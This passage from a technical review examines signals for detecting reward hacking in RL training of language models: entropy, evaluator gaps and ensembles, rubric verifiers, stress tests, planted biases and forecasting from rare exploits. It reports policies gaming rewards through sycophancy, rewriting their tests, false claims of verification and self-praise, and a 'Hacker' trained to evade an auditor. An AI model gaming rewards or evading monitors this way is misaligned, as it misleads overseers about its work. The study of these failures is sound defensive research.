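Jin and colleagues' results suggest that the curve describes what happens by default, and that a policy can improve without losing entropy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with an entropy bonus, an extra term in the objective that rewards randomness. The bonus switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and stayed near that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam kept rising and finished at 34%, compared with 31% for plain GRPO, whose entropy had collapsed.

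Jin and colleagues report 19 trained versions of this model across all their training methods, with final entropies from 0.015 to 0.88. Average maths accuracy rose from 20% before training to between 42% and 46% in every version, so final entropy was almost no help in predicting how good a version was at maths.

The correlation between entropy and accuracy also depended on the test. If gaining accuracy always reduced entropy, the correlation would be strongly negative on every test.

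| Test | Rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 |
| Minerva (maths) | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 (maths) | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 0.05 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 0.42 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 |

The strongest relation was on programming, although the training data contained only maths.

Entropy collapse coincided with worse calibration: the policy's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Before training, the model gave correct responses noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, and the gap was narrower in runs with lower entropy. A team monitoring training therefore can't assume that a confident policy has found a correct method.

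Yu and colleagues compared six training objectives on two model sizes and also found that entropy didn't reliably rank them by accuracy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its two models still scored 61% and 71% on MATH500 with a single attempt per problem. With 64 attempts per problem, the smaller GTPO model solved 86% of the problems at least once, while the untrained model solved 93%. For the larger model, the figures were 90% and 95%. So low entropy did little harm to the typical answer but reduced the range of problems the policy could solve. Each objective had only one run per model size, so small differences between them mean little.

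### What a collapse does predict

The best reason to watch entropy is that a policy with little entropy samples few new behaviours, and RL can reinforce only behaviour that the policy samples.

Suppose a new method requires an unusual choice at three separate points in a response. If the policy makes each choice 5% of the time, one rollout in 8,000 contains the method, so with 512 rollouts per step it appears about once every 16 steps. If training cuts each probability to 1%, one rollout in a million contains it, and it appears about once every 2,000 steps, which is longer than most runs last. The same arithmetic applies to an exploit that needs several unusual steps. Entropy collapse therefore makes both new skills and new exploits less likely to appear, but it doesn't remove an exploit that the policy already uses often.

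Low entropy also weakens the policy updates. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy. The policy therefore almost stops learning as entropy approaches zero.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026), which models GRPO training mathematically, treats a sharp drop in entropy as dangerous if it comes before reward levels off, but comparatively harmless afterwards, because by then the policy has learned most of what it was going to learn. This seems sensible, although it requires guessing whether a plateau is final. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* similarly describes some low-entropy runs as productive sharpening and advises reading entropy alongside validation scores.

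### Rising entropy can also mean trouble

A policy can have high entropy without exploring usefully. *What Broke & Why* describes a group of runs in which entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated without settling. Chen and colleagues also warn that too much entropy makes training unstable. Jin and colleagues' highest-entropy model, which learned only from negative-advantage tokens, scored 3.6% on programming, the same as before training, while plain GRPO reached 12%.

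A run can also collapse with a method designed to preserve entropy. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov blocks updates on some of the tokens with high covariance. In Yu and colleagues' larger Clip-Cov run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95% to 1%. Response length and the rate of finished answers would have shown this failure clearly, and both are easy to log.

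### Settings that change what the signal means

An entropy of 0.05 could be a collapse in one run and ordinary in another, because several training settings affect entropy directly.

Clipping is the most important of these. With the usual 20% limit, which GRPO shares with PPO, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, whose growth would raise entropy. The lower limit has the opposite effect because it keeps rare tokens from being pushed down further.

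| Setting in Jin and colleagues' runs | Final entropy |
|---|---|
| Default limits of 20%, four updates per batch | 0.018 |
| Upper limit raised to 28% | 0.54 |
| Lower limit raised to 28% | 0.016 |
| Default limits, one update per batch | 0.12 |

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the effect of clipping by training a small model on random rewards. The model had nothing to learn from them, but its entropy still changed depending on the clipping limits. Changing these limits halfway through a run is therefore likely to change entropy by itself. Jin and colleagues found that less varied training data generally led to lower entropy.

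Methods that deliberately control entropy pose a bigger problem for monitoring. KL-Cov, another of Cui and colleagues' methods, penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. According to *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for the training framework verl, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times higher than the level at which it plateaued under plain GRPO, and raised average maths accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 on a 32-billion-parameter one. Jin and colleagues saw no such gain on their own 7-billion-parameter model, where KL-Cov averaged 43.5% and plain GRPO 45.0%, so the benefit seems to depend on the setup. Hao and colleagues found that giving larger advantages to high-entropy tokens, which should encourage exploration, instead sped up the collapse once entropy had begun to fall.

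More recent methods steer entropy along a planned path. Chen and colleagues adjust the clipping limits during training so that entropy first rises and then falls. Another of their schedules raises entropy when it drops to 20% of its starting value and lowers it again when it passes an upper limit that shrinks over the run.

In runs like these, the entropy curve mostly reflects the controller, so it would make more sense to log how strongly the controller is acting. For example, the adaptive bonus in Jin and colleagues' experiment has a coefficient that grows at every step where entropy is below its target. If the coefficient keeps climbing while entropy stays flat, the reward is pushing the policy to become more certain, which the entropy chart alone would not show.

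### Does entropy fall before reward hacking?

The covariance formula gives a reason to doubt it. An exploit usually starts as a rare behaviour that earns a high reward, and rewarding rare behaviour raises entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that the same happens with whole responses, where the policy flattens when the rewards go to its unlikely responses.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if hacking is a single yes-or-no decision. The table uses the invented hacking curve from earlier sections and assumes 300-token responses.

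| Step | Share of rollouts that hack | Entropy of the decision (nats) | Contribution to average entropy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| 150 | 7.6% | 0.27 | 0.0009 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.0023 |
| 250 | 92.4% | 0.27 | 0.0009 |
| 300 | 99.3% | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

Entropy from the decision whether to hack peaks when half of the rollouts hack and falls only after that. Even the peak would be hard to see on a chart where average entropy is around 0.3. The decision's entropy values would be the same if the model were choosing whether to use a correct new technique.

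Entropy could change more if the hack also changes the rest of the response. Suppose ordinary responses average 0.30 nats per token and hacking responses average 0.05 because they all overwrite the tests in the same way. The overall average would be 0.28 at step 150 and 0.175 at step 200. This drop would be visible, but it would happen as the hacking spread, and a correct method that always follows the same steps would produce the same drop.

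A rising pass rate can also lower average entropy. Yu and colleagues found that failed rollouts had higher entropy than successful ones in all 12 of their trained models. When they compared rollouts on the same questions, the difference was still clear in 10 of the 12. Suppose failed rollouts average 0.4 and successful ones 0.3. If the pass rate rises from 30% to 90%, the overall average falls from 0.37 to 0.31, even though the average within each group hasn't changed. The test counts a successful hack as a pass, so hacking can cause the same shift. Logging entropy separately for passed and failed rollouts would remove this effect, but it wouldn't distinguish hacks from correct solutions.

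*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and added a small reward for correctly predicting the next observation. When every rollout in a group failed the task, their rewards differed mainly in this small addition, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scaled the difference up to a full-sized advantage. The agents learned to stay in situations that were easy to predict. Their predictions became perfect while their success rate fell to zero, which fits the definition of reward hacking used here.

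Wang then built an alarm that goes off when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95%, and episodes last at least 95% of the maximum length. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsing runs. On three other collapsing runs, the alarm went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse, and it gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. This is a better test than most proposed signals have had, because it used held-out runs and controls. However, three collapsing runs are too few to estimate recall well.

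However, two of the three conditions describe the exploit itself, since the agents were learning to produce near-perfect predictions in episodes that never finish. So the alarm probably detected hacking that was already under way and gave early warning of its worst consequence. The lead times are also for the combined rule, so they don't show how much entropy contributed.

Entropy alone was misleading in the same study. Wang also trained agents to predict observations through a separate training loss, without rewarding the predictions. In one such run, entropy fell to 0.04, which looked like a collapse, but the success rate then rose from 28% to 59% between steps 65 and 72. In another run with the same recipe and a larger model, entropy fell from 0.45 to 0.03 and the success rate stayed at zero for 130 steps. In the runs that collapsed because of the prediction reward, entropy later recovered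 to between 0.39 and 0.52, so someone who checked the chart late would have seen a normal value.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) do claim, in *Pessimism's Paradox*, that low entropy makes reward hacking faster. They first trained three policies with DPO, each constrained to its starting model with a different strength, then optimised each policy against a group of learned reward models. The most tightly constrained policy hacked the most, with a damage score of 146, compared with 43 and 31 for the others. The researchers argue that the tighter constraint lowered entropy and left the policy with fewer ways to improve without hacking the reward.

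Their measurements don't support that explanation. The three policies started with almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the one that hacked the most gained a little entropy during RL. Their proof also shows entropy rising with the strength of the constraint, which is the opposite of what they set out to prove.

No published study seems to show that a fall in entropy by itself comes before reward hacking, and at least one experiment is a counterexample. When Li and colleagues used a frozen value model as the reward, accuracy fell by almost half from its peak while entropy barely changed.

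## Comparing reward models and independent evaluators

Explained variance, KL divergence and entropy can change in the same way whether the model has found an exploit or a correct new method, because none of them measures whether a response deserved its reward. A second evaluator measures this, though imperfectly. When the run's own reward model scores a new kind of answer highly and an independent evaluator scores it badly, someone should read those answers. However, evaluators often make the same mistakes, in which case both will score a bad answer highly.

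### The gap and the spread

The team scores a sample of recent rollouts with evaluators that play no part in the reward, then tracks how those scores differ from the reward model's. Reward models use arbitrary scales, so the scores need standardising first. For each evaluator, the team scores a few hundred responses from the starting model, then subtracts their mean from every later score and divides the result by their standard deviation.

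Two numbers are worth tracking for each response. The gap is the training evaluator's score minus the average score from the other evaluators. The spread, or evaluator disagreement, is the standard deviation of all the scores.

Suppose a run optimises against reward model A and uses reward models B and C only for monitoring. The table shows invented scores for three answers, with an expert's judgement on the same scale.

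| Answer | A | B | C | Gap | Spread | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Falsely claims to have checked every figure | 2.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2.55 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Padded to five times the length, with an error | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

Only reward model A overrates the false claim, so the error shows up in both numbers. The padded answer is worse than the good one, but all three reward models favour length, and their scores for the two answers have the same spread.

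A simple model explains the difference:

score = true quality + shared error + own error

Subtracting one evaluator's score from another's cancels the true quality and the error the evaluators share, so the gap and the spread depend only on each evaluator's own errors. Evaluators with a large shared error can therefore show low disagreement and still be wrong.

The gap is more useful for single responses than as an average. Suppose 2% of 256 answers make the false claim, and each has a gap of about 2.5. These five answers raise the average gap by about 0.05. If the gap varies across ordinary answers with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average has a standard error of 0.03, so the rise could easily be noise. But the five answers would be at the top of a list sorted by gap. This makes the gap one of the few signals that could reveal an exploit while it is still rare, as long as the other evaluators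 don't share the reward model's flaw.

### Ensembles of reward models

Extra evaluators usually come from an ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same preference data. An ensemble can help monitor a run, and it can also make the reward more conservative if the run optimises the models' average score, their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

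In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that reward model ensembles help to reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues agreed that year, but concluded in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises the reasons. Reward models that do equally well on familiar responses can give very different scores once the policy moves away from them, so disagreement between the models is informative. But some failures affect every member of an ensemble, even when the members start from differently pretrained models.

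Adding more models to the ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. If the shared error and each model's own error both have a variance of 0.5, the error of the average has a variance of 1.0 with one model, 0.67 with three and 0.55 with ten, and it never falls below 0.5. In practice the problem is worse, because training pushes the policy toward responses where the remaining error is large.

Later experiments support this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a small model learned to solve maths problems while four models from different families judged its solutions. Its reward was the average log-probability they assigned to answering "Yes" when asked to judge a solution. True accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, which probably made the problem worse.

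In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging an ensemble of reward models helps in PPO. With Llama-3.1-8B and a single reward model, PPO raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34% to 68%, and the rate of programs that game their tests from 4% to 57%. With the ensemble, the rates reached 50% and 41%, which removes about half of the increase in sycophancy and under a third of the increase in test gaming. They also tried a method that uses disagreement to find flaws in the reward model and retrain it. They attribute the method's remaining failures to biases that the reward models share from their training data.

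Disagreement also hasn't worked well for choosing which responses people should label next. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports a negative result from three seeds and cites a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. Choosing training data is a different task from giving early warnings, but both rely on disagreement to show where the reward model is wrong.

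Ensembles also take more compute to train and run. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, in which one network has several output layers or several small sets of added weights (known as LoRA adapters). An earlier comparison found the adapters more effective against reward hacking. Dropout, the method behind Abahana's uncertainty penalty, takes even less compute because it needs only one reward model. These designs probably make shared errors more common, since the members share most or all of their weights.

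### A stronger verifier

Another option is to compare the training evaluator with a better one that is too expensive to use on every rollout. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) did this for medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good answer should meet. During GRPO training, one language model (the verifier) decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test questions against the same rubrics.

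They tracked an exploitation rate. At each check, they took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Training verifier's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | rose from 63% to 75% |
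| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, support the panel's scores. On that benchmark, the medical policy trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger verifier kept its gains.

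The exploitation rate can rise even when the policy isn't exploiting the verifier any more than before. A verifier that makes random errors will newly credit some criteria at every check, even if the answers haven't changed. If 40 of these errors occur per check and real improvement adds 100 correct new credits, the rate is 29%. If improvement slows and adds only 20, the same 40 errors produce a rate of 67%. This could explain some of the rise in the weak-verifier runs.

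The panel also isn't clearly better than the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 and the panel members scored 79 to 81, so the rates of 15–28% may largely reflect disagreement between equally good graders. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

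Their most striking result came from having the same three judges compare answers with and without the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without them, it preferred the starting model's answers on 78%. After training, completeness was 1.1 points higher on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness was 0.9 points lower and conciseness was 2.9 points lower.

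The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy could therefore gain reward by writing longer answers with more claims. Three frontier models from three companies would have missed this problem if they had all used the flawed rubrics, so it seems worth having at least one evaluator judge overall quality without the rubrics.

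### The self-internalisation gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a signal that needs no second evaluator. It compares the policy's normal output with its output when it is given the rubric.

At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers per question. They then computed the log-probability of each answer twice under the same policy, with and without the rubric in view:

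gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric), per token

If an answer's average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap nearer zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. The negative of the gap estimates a KL divergence between the current policy with and without the rubric, so it doesn't require a copy of the starting model.

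The gap followed the panel's score closely, with a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. In the weak-verifier runs, the gap peaked mid-training and then levelled off or reversed while the training reward was still rising. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. It peaked 75 steps before the panel's score with a 32-billion-parameter policy, and at the same time with policies of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

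That makes the gap's peak a good stopping rule but not much of an early warning. A peak is visible only after a few lower readings, which means a delay of perhaps 50 to 75 steps with one check every 25 steps. The choice of stopping point also made only a modest difference in the medical weak-verifier runs, where it was measured. Stopping at the gap's peak gave up at most 0.13% of the best panel score, and stopping at the training reward's peak gave up 0.45% to 1.81%. Each configuration had only one seed.

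The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because it uses the rubric as the target. In the strong-verifier runs, the gap kept improving until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Distance inside a reward model

A reward model turns each response into a long list of numbers before reducing it to one score. Two responses with the same score can have very different lists, so a response that exploits the reward model might have an unusual list even when its score looks normal.

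*InfoRM* (2024) trains a reward model to keep only the information that predicts human preferences and discard the rest. Its Cluster Separation Index then measures how far the policy's responses have moved away from those of the starting model:

1. Group the policy's responses into clusters in the reward model's internal space.
2. Find the centre of each cluster and its distance to the nearest response from the starting model.
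3. Add up the distances, weighting each by the number of responses in its cluster.

Suppose 256 responses all lie in clusters at a distance of 0.5, which gives an index of 128. If 16 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 6, the index rises to 216. A behaviour in 6% of responses would be easy to see, but only if it lies that far from normal responses.

In the *InfoRM* experiments, the index changed abruptly when outliers appeared, and these outliers matched overoptimised responses. The index is therefore a coincident signal, because it changes only once hacked responses appear. A follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), found the same pattern with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a response lies from the starting model's responses, scaled by how much those responses normally vary in each direction. Ordinary responses from RL training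 stayed close to the starting model's.

*InfoRM* reports that the index doesn't work with standard reward models, where outliers only weakly match overoptimised responses. The index also depends on distance from old behaviour, so like KL it could flag correct new methods and miss exploits that were already common.

### Evaluator Stress Tests

Researchers can also test a single evaluator by having it score altered versions of the same answer. If a summary's score drops when someone turns its bullet points into paragraphs, the evaluator was rewarding the bullet points. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) develops this test into a detector.

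The method makes five versions of an answer with a different format and the same content, and five with different content wording and the same format. It measures the average drop in score for each set, then computes

G = format drop / (format drop + content drop + a small constant)

A value of G above 0.6 counts as gaming. Automatic checks discard altered versions whose meaning has changed too much. The full detector also tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and checks for correct answers with invalid reasoning.

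Akter and colleagues say that G lies between 0 and 1, but the formula gives about 1.6 for their example of gaming, which has a format drop of 0.31 and a content drop of −0.12. It's also unclear why a small content drop should be suspicious, since a good paraphrase shouldn't lower the score of a good answer.

They report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on language-model tasks: summarisation, instruction following, safety and long answers with citations. Three people labelled 1,200 response pairs, and each label needed at least two votes. Agreement was high. This method is reasonable, but it can only cover gaming that people recognise.

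The headline figures are less convincing. They match the results for a single condition (summarisation with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO training and GPT-4 as the judge). Other tables in the paper give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector on all 1,200 pairs. On the same data, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.734, compared with 0.687 for disagreement within a reward model ensemble. Without the stress test it was 0.694, so the stress test seems to help a little.

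The RL figures, 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall, don't appear to come from a test of the method. They are based on 2,156 episodes from video games, simulated robots and grid worlds, which three RL experts labelled. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures, for the same number of episodes, as the results of six detectors that don't use stress tests. Two of those detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, which a team usually can't measure during training.

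Akter and colleagues also claim a median warning of three checkpoints, out of ten per run. They measure this back from the point where human raters prefer the policy's answers less than half the time, so the gaming is already under way when the alarm goes off. In the summarisation runs they describe, the correlation tracker raised the alarm at checkpoint 4 with GPT-4 as the judge and at checkpoint 3 with Llama-3-70B. But their protocol reserves checkpoints 1 to 5 for calibration and allows no alarms during them, so someone following it would have had to wait until checkpoint 6 and would have lost most of the warning time. The tracker also needs human ratings at each checkpoint, although they describe the system as needing human labels only for calibration and occasional recalibration.

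The stress test on its own missed most exploits that don't depend on format. It caught 14% of confident hallucinations, 12% of sycophantic answers and 18% of fabricated citations, while the correlation tracker caught 67% to 71% of these. Most of the tracker's detections evidently came from comparing the judge with people, which is expensive but doesn't require guessing the exploit in advance.

### Planting a known bias

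It's hard to test any of these signals without knowing exactly when hacking began. CHERRL, the testbed by Wang and colleagues discussed earlier, avoids this problem by planting the flaw deliberately. A second judge adds a bonus to the clean score whenever an answer has a chosen feature.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction following and health questions, with four planted biases for each: particular words, a fixed format, a warm tone and self-praise. Hacking emerged in six of the eight runs. How long it took to appear varied a lot and seemed to depend on whether the feature was already more common in good answers. They measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful answers have the feature more often than unsuccessful ones.

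| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, runs with a higher odds ratio had an earlier onset. This is plausibly because, when good answers tend to contain the feature, training reinforces it along with them, and the policy finds the bonus sooner. The odds ratio was a leading signal here, since its measurement ended before any of the onsets. But with only three runs per task, chance alone would produce the right order one time in six for a single task and one time in 36 for both. To use the odds ratio as a warning, a team would also have to know which feature to watch.

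Wang and colleagues' results include an example of evaluators with a shared bias. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 24% on IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, while a policy trained without the planted bias scored 33%. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5, so a team that used Arena-Hard as its independent check would have picked the wrong policy. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hacked style raises scores from the Arena-Hard judge.

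CHERRL's clean score has the same limitation. Both judges are Qwen3.5-27B, so the clean score leaves out the planted bias but keeps any biases the model already had. Real flaws are also likely to be more complicated than the planted bias, which is a fixed bonus for one feature.

The testbed's own detector, an agent that searches the training logs for signs of hacking, dated the six onsets with a total error of 120 steps, compared with 269 for the Claude Sonnet agent. It cost about $0.05 per run, but it too works only on finished runs.

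### Cost and frequency

A second evaluator doesn't need to score every rollout. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the 7-billion-parameter policy generated about a million answers over 475 steps, and the training verifier graded all of them. Having three judges grade 300 answers every 25 steps comes to about 17,000 gradings, less than 2% as many. A frontier model costs much more per grading than GPT-4o-mini, so these checks could still be a noticeable part of the budget, but they're unlikely to make up most of the cost of a large run.

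The interval between checks limits how early an alarm can come. On the invented hacking curve from earlier sections, the share of rollouts that hack grows from 7.6% at step 150 to 22% at step 175. A team that checks every 25 steps and narrowly misses the exploit at step 150 would not check again until it was nearly three times as common.

A sensible compromise is to run a lightweight evaluator, such as a second reward model, on every step and send the answers whose scores differ most from the training reward to the more resource-intensive evaluator. A small random sample of answers should also go to the resource-intensive evaluator, because the lightweight one will not reveal errors it shares with the training reward.

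### When the policy trains against the second evaluator

Developers may be tempted to add a useful evaluator to the reward. Training then rewards the policy for exploiting the evaluator's errors, so a good score from it is no longer independent evidence. For example, when Li and colleagues used a frozen value model as the reward, the policy exploited the value model's bias toward short responses within 100 steps.

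Beigi and colleagues' Adversarial Reward Auditing tries to prepare an evaluator for this. It first trains two models against a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that learns to earn high reward without being detected, and the Auditor is a small network that learns to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor estimates the probability that a response is genuine. It also keeps training on old exploits that it missed, so that it doesn't forget them.

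The second stage is ordinary RL with a modified reward:

reward = reward model's score × (Auditor's probability)^γ

In one test, the reward model scored genuine and exploitative responses almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor gave them average ratings of 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, a response that the Auditor rates at 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one rated at 0.21 keeps 4%.

With the Auditor, the sycophancy rate on Llama-3.1-8B ended at 36%, close to the 34% before training. Test gaming ended at 18%, much lower than the ensemble's 41% but well above the original 4%.

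The Auditor's average ROC-AUC was 0.82, but Beigi and colleagues also report error rates of 4% to 9%, which would imply a higher ROC-AUC on the same data. The error rates therefore probably come from an easier test. The Auditor transferred poorly between code and the other tasks, with a ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, so it might miss kinds of exploits that the Hacker never found.

They argue that retraining the reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. The same objection applies to the Auditor, which stays frozen during the second stage. They expect its adversarial training to make it robust enough, and it held up better than the alternatives they tested, but a policy that is more capable or trained for longer could still find its weaknesses. Updating the evaluator during training isn't guaranteed to work either. In their survey of reward hacking in large models,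 Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on shared blind spots.

An evaluator can also lose its independence even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose a team trains ten equally good policies and keeps the one that its second evaluator scores highest. If the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen policy's score will be about 1.5 too high on average. Using the evaluator to choose stopping points, learning rates or training data has a similar effect. A team that uses its second evaluator for such decisions needs another one just for monitoring, and a small set of human ratings may be the best option.

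## Forecasting reward hacking from rare exploits and model internals

An independent evaluator can catch an exploit only after the policy has used it in a response. Two other approaches could give a team more time to respond. If the team already knows about an exploit, it can track how often the policy uses it while it is still rare, then extrapolate. The team can also measure how well the policy understands cheating, by questioning it or by reading its internal activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). Both approaches have given warning in experiments, but mostly for exploits the researchers had already identified.

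### How long a rare word takes to spread

The simplest test of extrapolation is Prime Intellect's keyword experiment, the source of the earlier "Tuesday" example. Each run rewarded a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for using a different word in its forest stories, and training lasted 100 steps with 128 rollouts per step.

Suppose the odds of a hack grow by a constant factor at each step. The hacking rate then follows a logistic curve, like the invented one used in earlier sections. If the rate starts at h₀ and the log-odds grow by k per step, half of all rollouts hack at

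t50 = (1/k) × ln((1 − h₀)/h₀)

"Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and took 18 steps to reach half of the stories, so k = ln(63)/18 = 0.23. "Forgotten" started at 7.81% and took 11 steps, which gives nearly the same k. The formula fails for rarer words.

| Rewarded word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Logistic prediction, k = 0.23 | Chance that a batch of 128 contains the word at its starting rate |
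|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | nearly 100% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 87% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 45% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 33% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 28 | 18% |

Part of the delay may arise because training can't reinforce a word that the policy doesn't sample. At 0.16%, only about 18% of batches contain the word. This can't explain the whole delay, because the first "Tuesday" should still appear after five or six steps on average, and the run was more than 70 steps behind the prediction.

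The growth rate k may also be lower while a behaviour is rare. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours, where training changes only the share of each. In this model, plain gradient ascent on the average reward makes the log-odds of a rewarded behaviour grow at a rate proportional to h(1 − h), where h is its current share. The log-odds of a behaviour at 0.16% then grow about a tenth as fast as those of one at 1.56%. Scaled to match "midnight", this rule predicts 56 steps for "ocean", 83 for "copper" and 165 for "Tuesday". All three predictions are too high, so the actual growth seems to fall between the two rules.

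The starting rates are also rough. All six are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that Prime Intellect checked 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one of them. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%.

A team can use the same formula during a run. Suppose a detector finds a known exploit in 1% of rollouts over ten steps and in 2% over the next ten. The log-odds have grown by 0.70, so k is 0.07 per step and half of all rollouts should hack about 55 steps later. With 256 rollouts per step, counting error alone widens this estimate to between 41 and 85 steps. Hacking could also reach half of rollouts sooner than forecast, because growth in the keyword runs seems to have sped up as the words became more common.

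When the policy learned to include the rewarded word "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points, and the shares for eight other words shifted by more than five points. Logging word frequencies might therefore reveal a hack that nobody was looking for. It wouldn't reveal every hack, since rewarding "copper", which fits easily into a forest story, changed almost nothing else.

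### Competition from honest reward

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the intended task. The secret word was now "silver", and the prompts set explicit rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences. The reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the rules and a hidden score for using the word.

| How the visible score worked | What happened to it | Steps until half of rollouts used "silver" |
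|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | at its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | at its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. This makes sense, because when every story in a group gets the same visible score, only the secret word separates good rollouts from bad ones. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so a difference like 47 against 51 could easily be due to the random seed, but the gap between 38 and 77 is more convincing.

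Two attempts to block the hack backfired. One added a rule against using the letter "v", which appears in "silver". The rule was hard to follow and held the visible score down, and hacking increased. The other told the model not to write about metals, and takeoff came at step 41 instead of step 64. In a 3-billion-parameter model, it came at step 53 instead of step 66.

Scarce honest reward can also bring hacking back after it has faded. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. The runs went through three phases:

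- In the first 10 steps or so, many rollouts rewrote the tests but still failed, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass.
- From about step 10 to step 25, the policy mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
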